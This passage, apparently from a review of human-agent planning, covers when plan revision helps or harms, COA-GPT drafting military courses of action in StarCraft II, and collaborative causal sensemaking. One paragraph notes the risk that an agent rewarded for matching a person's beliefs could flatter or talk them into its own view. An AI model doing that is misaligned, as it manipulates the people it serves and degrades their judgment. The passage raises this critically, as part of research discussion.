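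*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that people who are short of time attend to fewer cues and may decide on less evidence. Its recommendations, which draw on this research and on workshops with experts, include preparing routines in advance. The traveller and her agent could simulate a late first flight before she leaves home and agree what to do, instead of starting the cycle while she runs through an airport.

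### When revising does harm

The stopping rule for simulations assumes that an extra one does no harm beyond its cost. An extra revision can turn a sound plan into a bad one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for this. Let *b* be the probability that the current plan is sound, *α* the chance that a revision fixes a bad plan, and *β* the chance that it breaks a sound one. One more revision changes the probability of a sound plan by

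(1 − *b*) × *α* − *b* × *β*,

so it helps only when *b* < *α* / (*α* + *β*). If revisions fix 40% of bad plans and break 10% of sound ones, the agent should stop once it is at least 80% sure of the plan.

Wu and colleagues tested this with small models, mostly on mathematics problems. Under conditions chosen to make revision unreliable, five compulsory revisions reduced the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 11.6%. Their rule allowed an average of 0.72 revisions and ended at 72.2%, which was not clearly better than never revising. Under favourable conditions, five revisions raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%, so a fixed number of revisions can help or do serious harm depending on the conditions.

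The rule needs estimates of *α* and *β*, which Wu and colleagues obtained from up to 300 labelled examples. A personal assistant would seldom have that many for one user's trips. It could at least keep the earlier plan unless the new one does clearly better on the same checks. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar fallback when the estimates are unreliable.

### Military courses of action

Military staffs go through much of this cycle by hand. In the US Army's planning process, they draft several courses of action, play them out against likely enemy responses, compare them and recommend one to the commander. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, describe current command processes as slow and linear. They want AI systems to generate and analyse options together, with staff giving feedback along the way. They consider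 several problems unsolved, including how to infer people's intentions over a long operation and how to combine their feedback when it conflicts.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) uses versions of GPT-4 to draft courses of action within seconds. A commander describes the mission, chooses one of the drafts and asks for changes in ordinary language.

The system was tested in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and seize an objective. Each version of the system produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. The best version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods and 3.4% lower than a human expert who controlled the units throughout the game.

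The human feedback was the same two scripted comments for every plan, one of which was an instruction for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit, so this experiment did not test commanders making decisions with AI. The simulations ran only after a plan had final approval, so their results were never used to revise it. The enemy also followed simple rules, and most of its units defended fixed positions.

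COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit kept its initial order for the whole battle, while the other methods could issue new orders, as in receding-horizon control. The score partly hid these losses because it added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost, so an even exchange counted as zero. A commander might well value such an exchange differently, and would need the casualty figures as well as the score.

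### Revising beliefs as well as plans

If plans keep failing for the same reason, the beliefs behind them may be wrong. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) proposes that a person and an agent build, test and revise a shared model of what causes what. In the paper's example, a physics student misapplies Newton's third law. An ordinary agent would assign a worksheet, but the proposed agent notices that her diagrams are right and her explanations are wrong, and asks the teacher whether the wording could be confusing her. The teacher and the agent test this idea together, and the teacher switches from diagrams to vocabulary.

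In this proposal, either the person or the agent may be wrong about the facts, and they use evidence to settle disagreements, whereas model reconciliation assumes that the agent is right. The shared model could be a diagram of causes and effects that both can edit and that is saved between sessions. If the traveller added that a friend could drive her from another airport, the agent could use this in every later plan. After making a mistake, the agent could show her what it had changed in the diagram, which would give her a better reason to trust it again than an apology would.

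Jain and Khurana sketch a training objective that rewards success at the task and penalises differences between the person's and the agent's beliefs and goals:

task reward − *λ*₁ × difference in beliefs − *λ*₂ × difference in goals,

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each difference matters. The obvious danger is that an agent could reduce the differences by flattering the person or by talking them into its own view. Jain and Khurana recognise both risks and want agents to challenge beliefs that conflict with the evidence, but how to reward that is an open question. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not tested the idea in an experiment.

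### Comparing the cycle with plan approval

The studies that come closest to testing the whole cycle each leave out a part of it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people could edit plans but saw no simulated consequences. In Hossain's study, people saw the combined consequence of an agent's actions but could only approve or refuse the request. Users of DoubleAgents rehearsed and corrected the agent's work, but the study had no comparison group. None of these studies compared the full cycle with plan approval alone.

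A study could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would approve or reject a plan, the second would also see its simulated consequences, and the third could also revise the plan and simulate it again. Some of the plans should be sound, so that the study can count revisions that make a plan worse as well as mistakes caught. The same agent should also revise the plans without human help, because the third group could do better than the first and still do worse than the agent alone.
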